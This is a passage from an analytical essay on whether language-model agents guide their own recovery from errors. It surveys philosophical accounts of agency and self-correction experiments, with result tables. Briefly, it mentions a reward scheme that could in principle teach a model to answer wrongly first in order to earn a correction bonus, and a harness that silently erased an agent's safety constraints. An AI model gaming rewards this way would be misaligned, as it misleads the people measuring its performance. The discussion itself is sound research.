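The outside-checks objection is strongest when the harness makes the correction alone. Suppose a harness resends any failed call up to three times before it shows the result to the model. The agent tries to fetch the competition rules, and the connection drops. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of failing, all four attempts fail with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, so the call gets through about 99.8% of the time.

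The model wrote the call once, and no sign of the failure ever reached it. We could replace it with a much weaker model, or with a script that always writes the same call, without changing the recovery rate. A counter in the harness, rather than the model, compensated for the interference roughly as Frankfurt requires.

The same harness cannot fix the empty file location. It sends the faulty call four times and gets the same rejection each time. To recover, the agent needs a new call with the right location, which the model has to work out from the context. Replacing the model with the script would prevent recovery in this case.

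Retry handlers like this are in common use. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, mention one in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, and a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance on reflecting about the failure. They classify errors by the response each one calls for:

| Error | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A dropped connection | Repeat the same call |
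| Fixable | A required field is empty | Call again with the corrected value |
| Unrecoverable | The agent lacks permission | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the context |

A handler that only repeats calls suits transient errors, but even then it can do harm. A call can time out even though the operation succeeded, so a handler that resends a booking may book the same seat twice.

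Between these extremes, the harness, the software that runs the model, can diagnose the error and leave the model to write the next call. Woo and colleagues built a harness layer that detects a failed call, classifies the error and adds advice, such as that the failure is temporary and the same call should work. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, the layer raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a smaller benchmark of 24 tasks.

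The layer left the models unchanged, so the ToolMaze gain came from the software around them. Woo and colleagues point out that when a note states what to do next, a correct action shows that the model can follow guidance, not that it can diagnose the error unaided. Someone who saw only the correct next call could easily credit the model with the diagnosis.

### How much of the success belongs to the harness?

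*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that work through long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. It concludes that the difference between systems that finish long tasks and systems that don't is "increasingly a property of the harness".

Chen and colleagues are more cautious in their own discussion. Part of the evidence is that there is far more research on coordinating several agents and on recovery than on the basic loop, but this may be because changing a harness takes fewer resources than changing a model. Some elaborate harnesses also make performance worse. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how to divide credit between the model and the harness, and they found no controlled comparison that would answer it.

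Even a controlled comparison might not yield a single figure for the harness's share. Suppose a weak model completes 20 of 100 tasks in a plain harness and 50 in a better one, while a strong model completes 50 and 90. Upgrading both adds 70 successes, of which the harness appears to contribute 30 if it is upgraded first and 40 if it is upgraded second. Because the effect of each upgrade depends on the other, reporting all four results is more informative than attributing a percentage of the recovery to the harness.

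The most direct reply to the outside-checks objection is that the harness is part of the agent. Chen and colleagues use "agent" for the model and its prompting alone, so any credit they give the harness is credit the agent doesn't get. If the agent is the model and harness together, a retry by the harness happens within the agent. Shepherd is willing to count relevant tools as part of an agent, which gives this reply some support.

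But the reply needs a principled limit on what counts as part of the agent. The critics in LLM-Modulo can include human experts, and it would be absurd to defend the agent's guidance by counting a human reviewer as part of the agent. Showing that the retry counter lies inside the boundary does little to help, because Buehler asked why a correction belongs to the whole agent, and the counter looks as local as the process that dilates a pupil. The empty field gives the defender a better case, since that correction combined information from the user's request, the tool's description and the error message. It is still an open question whether combining information in this way is enough to make the correction the agent's own.

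### Whether there is an agent at all

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, would not be moved by a better division of credit. They belong to a tradition that explains minds through the activity of living bodies in their surroundings, and they set three conditions for autonomous agency:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its environment.
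- **Normativity:** the system's need to keep itself going determines what counts as good or bad for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its interaction with the environment, and regulates that interaction by its own norms.

Their model case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism builds both its working parts and the membrane around them, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad for it. It improves its own situation by swimming towards the sugar. They allow that a network of habits can also sustain itself and generate norms, so the conditions are not limited to metabolism.

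Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail the individuality condition because people and machines maintain them, and because running a model neither produces nor alters it. In their view, models also fail the normativity condition, because nothing is at stake for them and their standards come from training targets that people chose. Models fail the asymmetry condition only in part. A model runs only when prompted, but it also reads its own earlier outputs, and Barandiaran and Almendros accept that memory, planning and tools make it more of a source of what happens.

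Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish an action from an operation, which they define as a sequence of events that an observer can interpret as leading to some end. Rosenblueth and his co-authors required little more than this in their definition of purposeful behaviour. For Barandiaran and Almendros, only the agent itself can make behaviour an action, so filling in the empty field would be an operation. Their answer to Buehler's question is that a correction belongs to a system when it serves norms that arise from the system's own activity. This answer is fairly definite, and more so than any the affirmative view offers.

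A defender can reply that these are conditions for autonomy and that guidance requires less. Neither Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour nor Shepherd's definition of control includes self-maintenance. Barandiaran and Almendros reject the view that minds are information-processing systems, but grant that language models would comfortably count as agents if it were true. However, Frankfurt also required the guidance to be the agent's own, and he could take it for granted that a person or a spider is an individual. The defender still has to explain what makes a model and its harness an individual, beyond the convenience of treating them as one.

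Barandiaran and Almendros's one piece of behavioural evidence is that ChatGPT can often identify its mistakes when asked about them, but never realises that it has made one unless prompted. They take this as a sign that it has no norms of its own. An agent that noticed a wrong result unprompted would refute this observation but not their argument, because the normativity condition concerns where norms come from, and an agent could learn to apply other people's norms very well.

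### Whether it stays the same agent

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, reach a similar conclusion without appealing to life. They argue that a system must have a stable identity before we can credit it with planning or reasoning. It must be distinguishable from its environment (identifiability) and remain the same agent while it runs (continuity). It must also stay recognisably the same across runs and under small disturbances (persistence), and its descriptions and actions must not contradict each other (consistency).

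Four features of language models make these conditions harder to meet. Models retain nothing from one exchange to the next, generate words partly at random, are highly sensitive to small changes in wording, and interact with the world only through text. Perrier and Bennett think memory and tools help but do not solve the problem. Memory gives the model more text to process but does not change the model itself. Two agents may also share a model and some of their stored memories, which makes it hard to draw a boundary between them.

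If the agent includes the harness, it carries the growing context forward, and the model's lack of memory is a fact about only one part of it. But suppose the harness sends the request that follows the error to a different company's model, which reads the same context and fills in the location. Calling the whole assembly an agent does not settle whether one agent has corrected its own mistake or a second agent has corrected the first one's. Perrier and Bennett can fairly ask for a rule that settles this.

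Randomness is less of a problem for the view that the agent guides its recovery. Bill's darts land in different places, but Shepherd measures Bill's control by how often he succeeds. An agent might take a different route on each run and still finish the task nearly every time. Shepherd would count that success rate as a high degree of control, even though Perrier and Bennett would see weak persistence in the changing routes.

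They also treat the matter as largely empirical and want developers to measure how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after deployment. If their version of the no-agent objection is right, behaviour should vary between identical runs and shift when someone rewords the task. They conjecture that models cannot become much more stable without losing versatility. An agent that became more stable while handling a wider range of tasks would be evidence against that conjecture.

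### Goals that come from a prompt

The no-agent objection can also rest on where the goal comes from. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) say that language agents lack "pure agential autonomy" because their behaviour remains "ultimately grounded in a human-written prompt", even though people often describe them as generating and storing goals and breaking them into sub-goals. They add that whether "agent" is the wrong word depends largely on how demanding one's notion of agency is.

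In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) make the demand more precise without requiring life or consciousness. They distinguish systems that can keep running without human feedback from systems whose behaviour is authentic, meaning it reflects what the individual system has experienced and learned. A robotic laboratory that designs experiments and learns from the results can keep running by itself, but people still prescribe what it does. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judge that the language models of the time were not agents, though they think an artificial agent may be possible. An agent that uses the record of its own failed tool calls has a little of the individual history they ask for, at least until the task ends.

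The obvious reply is that an agent can control how it pursues a goal that someone else set. A taxi passenger chooses the station, but the driver guides the car there and finds another route if a road is closed. Millière and Buckner deny only pure autonomy, which concerns who sets the goal, so on this point their view is compatible with the claim that the agent guides its own recovery.

However, a taxi driver takes on the passenger's goal for reasons of their own, such as earning a living, and could refuse the fare. Barandiaran and Almendros likewise place human tasks within a wider network of interests and plans. The agent's goal may be no more than a few lines in its context. Chen and colleagues describe research in which a harness shortened a long context and silently erased the agent's initial safety constraints. If the goal were erased in the same way, the agent might simply carry on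 towards something else. The taxi reply shows that an assigned goal is compatible with guidance, but not that the agent has adopted that goal.

### What each view predicts

None of these writers based a position on the four questions, so the predictions below are a reconstruction. The no-agent objection has two columns because only the version based on unstable identity leads to predictions about performance. "Nothing" means no performance result could settle the objection.

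| Question | The agent guides its recovery | Outside checks do the work | No agent: its norms or goals are not its own | No agent: its identity is unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it detect errors? | It notices some errors that no message announces | It misses most errors unless a tool, test or person signals them | Nothing | Nothing definite |
| Does its response fit the error? | Its new calls suit the kind of error and beat fresh attempts | Its responses are only as good as the feedback and retry rules | Nothing | The response changes with the wording of the error |
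| Does control last through a long task? | It keeps returning to course, even after its own mistakes | Control lasts only as long as the harness keeps supplying good checks | Nothing | Its goals and plans become less stable as the context grows |
| Can it repeat its success? | It succeeds often, including when circumstances change | It succeeds reliably only where good checks exist | Nothing | Its behaviour varies between identical runs and after small changes in wording |

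## Whether models can find their own errors without outside feedback

Researchers have tested whether language models notice their errors without an error message, mainly in models without tools. The model answers a question, reviews its answer with no new information, and then keeps or changes it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, and models did poorly at it in early tests.

### Review without feedback in 2023

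In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested four models on question sets that earlier researchers had used to argue for self-correction. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and HotPotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, which the models had to do here without a text to consult. After the model answered, the researchers prompted it to review its answer for problems, then prompted it again to answer using that review. The model went through both steps twice.

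The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GPT-3.5 answered the full question sets, and the other models answered samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotPotQA.

| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Review stops once the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
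| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama 2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

No model ended with higher accuracy than it started with. When GPT-3.5 changed a maths answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. A prompt to "find problems" implies that there are some, which may partly explain why GPT-3.5's accuracy collapsed on CommonSenseQA. But GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 received prompts that left open whether the answer was right, and their accuracy still fell under all three wordings. For GPT-4-Turbo the fall was sometimes only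 half a percentage point, or one question in 200, so the safest conclusion is that review did not help it.

The last column shows why earlier papers had reported gains. As in the HotPotQA test of Reflexion, the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so review could not lower the score, and even guessing would have looked like self-correction. On CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, reviewing raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 89.7%. Replacing every wrong answer with a random untried option in each of two rounds would have raised it to about 87.9%.

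*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputed the conclusion of *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using the same three question sets. Such disagreements arose partly because researchers had been testing different things under the name "self-correction". Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field to separate them in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*

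They set out what an experiment needs to show that a model can correct itself by its own abilities. The same model must answer and review, and it must have no information during the review that it lacked at the start. The procedure must not use the correct answer. The first answer must also be the best the model can give, because otherwise the review may only make up for a poor first prompt. Huang and colleagues had found this problem in an earlier experiment, where a model had to write a text that used every item on a list of 20 to 30 concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them. The review seemed to help a great deal. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts and the review reduced this to 75.1%.

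To judge whether self-correction is worth using, Kamoi and colleagues want researchers to compare it with other methods that use the same computing time. One simple alternative is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. In Huang and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 on maths problems, this method scored 88.2% with nine responses per problem, compared with 83.0% when three copies of the model criticised one another's answers.

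By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks using only its own criticism. Models could usually improve an answer when given reliable information about what was wrong with it, but they could not reliably produce that information themselves. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are easy to check. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately, which is easier than producing the list.

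### When a second look raises accuracy

A review can fail even if the model is fairly good at finding its mistakes, because it also puts right answers at risk. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the chance that the review fixes a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it spoils a right one. After the review, the right answers are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

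new accuracy = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The new accuracy is higher than *a* only if the review fixes more answers than it spoils:

(1 − *a*)*c* > *ab*

Suppose a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, so that *c* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05. If its initial accuracy is 0.60, the review raises it to 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.69. If its initial accuracy is 0.90, the same review lowers it to 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.885, because the model has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones that it can change by mistake.

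Rearranging the condition gives the first accuracy at which review stops helping:

*a* = *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Here that is 0.3 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.857. If *b* and *c* stayed the same from one round to the next, repeated reviews would move any model's accuracy towards this figure, whether it started above or below. A model that started at GPT-4's 95.5% on the maths problems would have to correct wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it made right ones wrong to keep its accuracy from falling.

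A fall in accuracy does not show that a model cannot detect its errors. At either starting point, the model in the example changes its wrong answers much more often than its right ones, so it must have some ability to tell them apart. The rates at which a model changes wrong and right answers are therefore more informative about guidance than the change in accuracy.

### Training a model to correct itself

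The first clear gain from intrinsic self-correction came from training models to do it. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on examples of successful corrections. Sometimes the model learned to fix the mistakes in the examples but not the different mistakes it made after training. In other cases it learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the second problem too, because a model can earn as much reward on the training problems by being right the first time as by correcting itself.

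Their method, SCoRe, trains the model in two stages. In the first stage, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those it gave before training. It can therefore do better only by improving on first answers that still contain the old mistakes. In the second stage, it earns a reward for both answers, and the second answer also earns a bonus:

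bonus = α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards for the first and second answers, and α is a constant. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reimplemented the method with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and α set to 10. A second answer then earns 11 if it fixes a mistake, loses 10 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and earns 1 if it keeps a right answer. This could in principle teach a model to give a wrong first answer so that it can correct it, but first answers became more accurate on the maths problems in the original experiments.

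After each first answer, the model receives the same instruction, which warns that there might be an error and asks it to correct any it finds. In one example, the model had to find the remainder when a product is divided by 7. It correctly reduced the problem to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but wrote that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, and reached the right answer, 3.

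Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash for the maths problems in MATH and Gemini 1.0 Pro for the programming problems in HumanEval. They report fixed and spoiled answers as shares of all problems. The table shows these figures converted to *c*, the share of wrong first answers that were fixed, and *b*, the share of right first answers that were spoiled.

| Task | Training | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*b*) | Accuracy after review |
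|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Before SCoRe | 52.6% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 41.4% |
| MATH | After SCoRe | 60.0% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 64.4% |
| HumanEval | Before SCoRe | 53.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval | After SCoRe | 52.4% | 31.9% | 5.7% | 64.6% |

On MATH, review lowered the untrained model's score by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. A model could get most of that improvement by never changing an answer. Still, the trained model did make some changes, and it made them selectively, fixing about one wrong answer in seven while spoiling about one right answer in 43. The programming result is better evidence that the model can find errors, because most of the improvement there came from fixing more wrong answers.

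The experiment also removes much of the concern that self-correction helps only by giving the model extra attempts. Taking the most common answer from 32 solutions to each maths problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while producing 16 solutions, having the model correct each one, and taking the most common answer raised it by 10.5. However, training required correct answers throughout and covered only one round of correction.

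### Which tasks allow it

Newer models can sometimes correct themselves without this kind of training, but it depends heavily on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) tested five models on problems whose answers vary in how easy they are to check. At one extreme was satisfiability, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a long logical formula comes out true. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires working through the formula. The paper also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which contains expert-level questions.

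Results for two of the models show how far the rates can vary. As before, the table converts the published figures into shares of the wrong and right first answers. "Gemini Pro" is Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the first two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.

| Model | Task | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*b*) | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Satisfiability | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
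| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE, multiple choice | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |
| Gemini Pro | Satisfiability | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro | BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |
| Gemini Pro | HLE, multiple choice | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

On satisfiability problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected nearly three quarters of its wrong answers without changing any right answers to wrong ones. The other four models also improved substantially or had almost no room to improve, and none changed many right answers to wrong ones. These results are hard to explain unless the models were checking their answers. They are evidence against the claim that language models cannot check plans or solutions by themselves, at least for this kind of problem.

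Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on HLE rose by 2.5 points even though it abandoned 77% of its right answers. Accuracy could still rise because so few of its first answers were right. Its final answer was right 23% of the time when its first answer had been right, and 12% of the time when its first answer had been wrong. A model that ignored its first answer and tried again would be right equally often in both cases, so Claude Haiku 4.5 had only a slight ability to tell which answers to keep. In Codenames, a word game in which one player gives clues to another, the same model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

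Stav and colleagues also had two other language models rate how easy it was to check an answer in each part of BBEH. Review tended to help more on the parts rated easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This agrees with Kamoi and colleagues' conclusion from two years earlier, although the ratings come from models rather than people. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with taking the most common of several answers, so their results are better evidence that models can find some errors than that review is the best use of computing time.

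Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, claims that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves. He gave three older models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, then asked each to correct the answers it had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat initially answered 94% of the problems correctly and fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 initially answered 66% correctly and fixed 45 of 168 errors (27%), while Claude 3 Haiku answered 70% correctly and fixed 43 of 148 (29%). Li suggests that a stronger model makes fewer errors and seldom slips in arithmetic, so its remaining mistakes come from misunderstanding the problem, which looking again does little to fix.

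The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. With only 30 errors, DeepSeek-Chat's true rate could lie anywhere from about 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both weaker models. The gap is much clearer after up to three rounds of review, when DeepSeek-Chat had fixed 20% and the others more than 60%. But the models sorted their own errors into types, and a model that misinterprets a problem may not identify its type of error reliably.

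Li also reports that GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers as wrong and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%. He showed the models only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%, and the figures cannot show whether a model was good at detecting errors or just tended to call answers wrong. Claude 3 Haiku fixed 29% of its errors while recognising only 10%, so it must have reached some right answers by working through the problem again without identifying a mistake. DeepSeek-Chat had the most control of the three in Shepherd's sense, because it solved the most problems, so a lower rate of correction does not mean less control.

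### Reasoning models

Even reasoning models often do badly at reviewing their finished answers. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four established review methods on two such models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, using number puzzles, word sorting, chess problems and competition maths. Every method lowered both models' average scores. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 69% to between 45% and 63%, and o3-mini fell from 73% to between 49% and 72%.

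Some of the losses came on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24 and answers are easy to check. DeepSeek-R1 solved 85% of these puzzles at first, but only 52% after one of the methods had prompted it to criticise and refine its answers. Evidently, a model given such a prompt may not check its answer even when checking is easy. Wan and colleagues proposed a different method, in which the model writes a general description of the task and then solves it again. This raised the averages to 78% for o3-mini and 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Because the method guides the model towards a new solution instead of having it look for the fault in the old one, the gain is weak evidence that the models recognised their errors.

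Small models may struggle even to diagnose a mistake. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong solutions and the right answers. Each model wrote a hint meant to help it solve the problem without revealing the answer, then tried again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average, and reasoning models gained no more than the others. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains.

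However, asking for a review after the final answer may miss most of a reasoning model's self-correction. If the model writes a wrong step and fixes it before answering, the experiment records a correct first answer. The later review covers only the errors the model didn't fix while working. To test whether a model corrects itself while working, an experimenter needs to insert an error into its reasoning and observe what follows.

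### The same error from another source

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models that do not write out extended reasoning. It placed the same error either in the user's message or in text labelled as the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes. In one version, the model continues from a reply that already contains the answer 3. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the answer 3, and the model replies. The benchmark used 286 questions of this very easy kind, 1,313 maths problems with errors added by another model, and 448 maths problems with errors that language models had actually made.

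He measured how often each model reached the right final answer despite the error, and defined the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's output) ÷ (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%. At that level, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error came from the user would reach it only 28.4% of the time when the error was in its own output. Since the models did much better when the user appeared to have made the error, they often had the knowledge to correct it but did not use it.

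Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, even though the word carries no information about what the mistake is. But all the inserted answers were wrong, so these figures don't show how often the same word would make a model change right answers to wrong ones. Under the condition for useful review, that could matter a great deal for a model that is usually right.

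The likely cause is that ordinary training examples seldom contain words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. The long reasoning examples used to train reasoning models often contain them. When Tsui trained one small model on 5,306 such examples, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%, even though almost none of the examples were about maths.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own output. The comparison is especially clear for Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without extended reasoning. With an error already in its output, it reached the right answer 12% of the time without reasoning and 84% with it. Adding "Wait" raised the rate without reasoning to 87%.

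Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a related experiment closer to the way agents work. They put a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's written reasoning and asked the model to check the work. In the other versions, they also added an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user message, a calculator tool's result or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly named the claim and rejected it.

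The table gives the percentage of 30 trials in which each model did so on maths problems.

| Model | Claim only in its own reasoning | Copy from the user | Copy from a tool | Copy from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning) | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

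The best label raised the rate significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. However, changing the label also meant that the model saw the claim twice, and a second copy close to the instruction to check might be easier to notice regardless of who seems to have written it. In a further test on Qwen2.5 72B, part of the increase came from marking off the copy without giving it a role, and the rest came from the role.

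Chen and colleagues also found that models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, and that moving the claim made errors more visible without improving final answers. This weakens the experiment as evidence against guidance, because Frankfurt requires behaviour to compensate for interference, and a model that returns to the right calculation has compensated even if it never mentions the mistake. Tsui's result is harder to dismiss because he scored the final answers.

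### Seeing the road

All guidance needs some source of information about how things are going. A driver who shuts his eyes soon loses control of the car, but that doesn't mean he lacked control while they were open. If an agent changes a date in the wrong file, it may not be able to find the mistake by rereading what it has written, because the evidence is in the file. So depending on feedback is not a defect, though failing to open the file and look might be.

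The experiments on review mostly concern a different kind of error, one that a model can check using only the text in front of it, such as 5 × 16 = 96. A model may still miss such an error because it lacks the necessary skill, as a new driver might fail to recognise ice. That limits how well it can guide its work, but it doesn't suggest that guidance is absent.

The case against control is stronger if a model would reject an error in a user's message but carries on from the same error in its own output. Such a model has the skill and information to correct the error but doesn't apply them to its own output. It seems to lack the readiness to intervene that Frankfurt's driver has. Shepherd's account leads to a similar judgement. Whether a sum is right doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a model that can correct it only when someone else did has control across only a narrow range of circumstances.

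How much the blind spot matters depends on how often it occurs with real errors. The headline figure of 64.5% describes mistakes that Tsui wrote into the models' output. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge or because they failed to use it, so for most of these errors there is no proof that the model could have recognised them in any setting. Tsui compares the blind spot to the human tendency to overlook one's own biases.

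The blind spot is small or absent in reasoning models, so it is also a poor reason to deny that they exercise guidance. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, so it would be risky to assume that those models have the blind spot or that they are entirely free of it.

When a tool-using agent makes a faulty call, the call stays in the context as the agent's own output, but its consequences come back as a tool result. An agent that overlooks a mistake in its own output may therefore still catch it from the tool result, provided that it pays attention to the result and the result is accurate.

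## How agents respond when a tool reports an error

The right response to a tool error depends on the error. An agent should normally retry the call if the tool is temporarily down, change the call if a required field is empty, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission.

An agent that responds to every error in the same way will still handle some errors correctly. One that always gives up responds correctly to refused permissions, and one that always retries copes well with outages. Success with one kind of error is therefore weak evidence that the agent responds to the content of the error message. An agent that guides its recovery should respond differently to different errors.

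### Telling three errors apart

Woo and colleagues wrote 60 short scenarios in which a model uses simple tools to look up things like flights, parcels and menus. The first call fails, and the researchers record what the model does next. Each scenario has three versions, in which the error is temporary, fixable or unrecoverable. The researchers finalized the scenarios and the analysis before collecting data. They also had the models always choose the most likely next word, so random variation cannot explain a difference between versions.

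The researchers also varied how the error reached the model. A chat model reads its context as a series of messages, each labelled as coming from the user, the model or a tool. A harness normally leaves the error in the tool's message. In the alternative version, they deleted the failed call and its result, and added a note to the user's message that gave the call and the error.

The table shows the percentage of correct next actions when neither version contained advice. The researchers added the last two models in an extension.

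| Model | Tool message: temporary | Tool message: fixable | Tool message: unrecoverable | Note: temporary | Note: fixable | Note: unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 48% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 2% | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 80% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 13% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
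| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 38% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 33% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 23% | 100% | 92% | 98% | 100% |

When the error appeared in the tool message, five of the six original models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. Qwen3-8B scored 0% on temporary errors, 2% on fixable ones and 100% on unrecoverable ones. A model that gave up after every error would score almost exactly the same, so the 100% is little evidence that Qwen3-8B recognizes unrecoverable errors. Llama-3.1-8B almost always called again after an error, although it usually corrected a fixable call instead of repeating it unchanged.

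The note changed this a great deal. Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and both 32B models now chose correctly at least 87% of the time for every kind of error, with no advice to follow. They could evidently tell the errors apart, though their behaviour after an ordinary tool message had mostly not shown it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the note seems mainly to have replaced one habit with another. It now always called again when it should, but stopped in only 30% of the cases where it should have.

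### Separating delivery from instruction

In other versions, Woo and colleagues added a sentence of advice about what to do next. If the model responds differently to a note with this advice than to an ordinary error message, the advice might be the cause, rather than the way the error was delivered. A test of delivery alone must include the same advice in both versions, or no advice in either.

The table above meets this condition because neither version contains advice. When both versions contained the same advice, four of the six models still did significantly better with the note, and none did significantly worse. Qwen3-8B repeated the call after a temporary error in 8% of cases when the tool message contained the advice and in 100% when the note did.

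Even so, replacing a tool message with a note changes several things at once. The note restates the call, appears in a user message and takes the place of the failed exchange. The researchers' second experiment separated some of these changes, using new scenarios and 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They publicly registered the plan for the seven smaller models beforehand but have only a local record of the plan for the six larger ones.

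| Delivery | Failed call and its result | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Kept | None |
| Advice in the tool message | Kept | Advice after the error |
| Note in the earlier user message | Deleted | Note and advice |
| Note in a new user message, without the failed exchange | Deleted | Note and advice |
| Note in a new user message, with the failed exchange | Kept | Note and advice |

The last three forms use exactly the same note and advice. Among the smaller models, moving the note from the earlier user message to a new one made almost no difference. Deleting the failed exchange lowered the average score by 3.8 percentage points in the smaller models and 1.9 in the larger ones, both within the 5-point margin the researchers had set for treating the two forms as equivalent.

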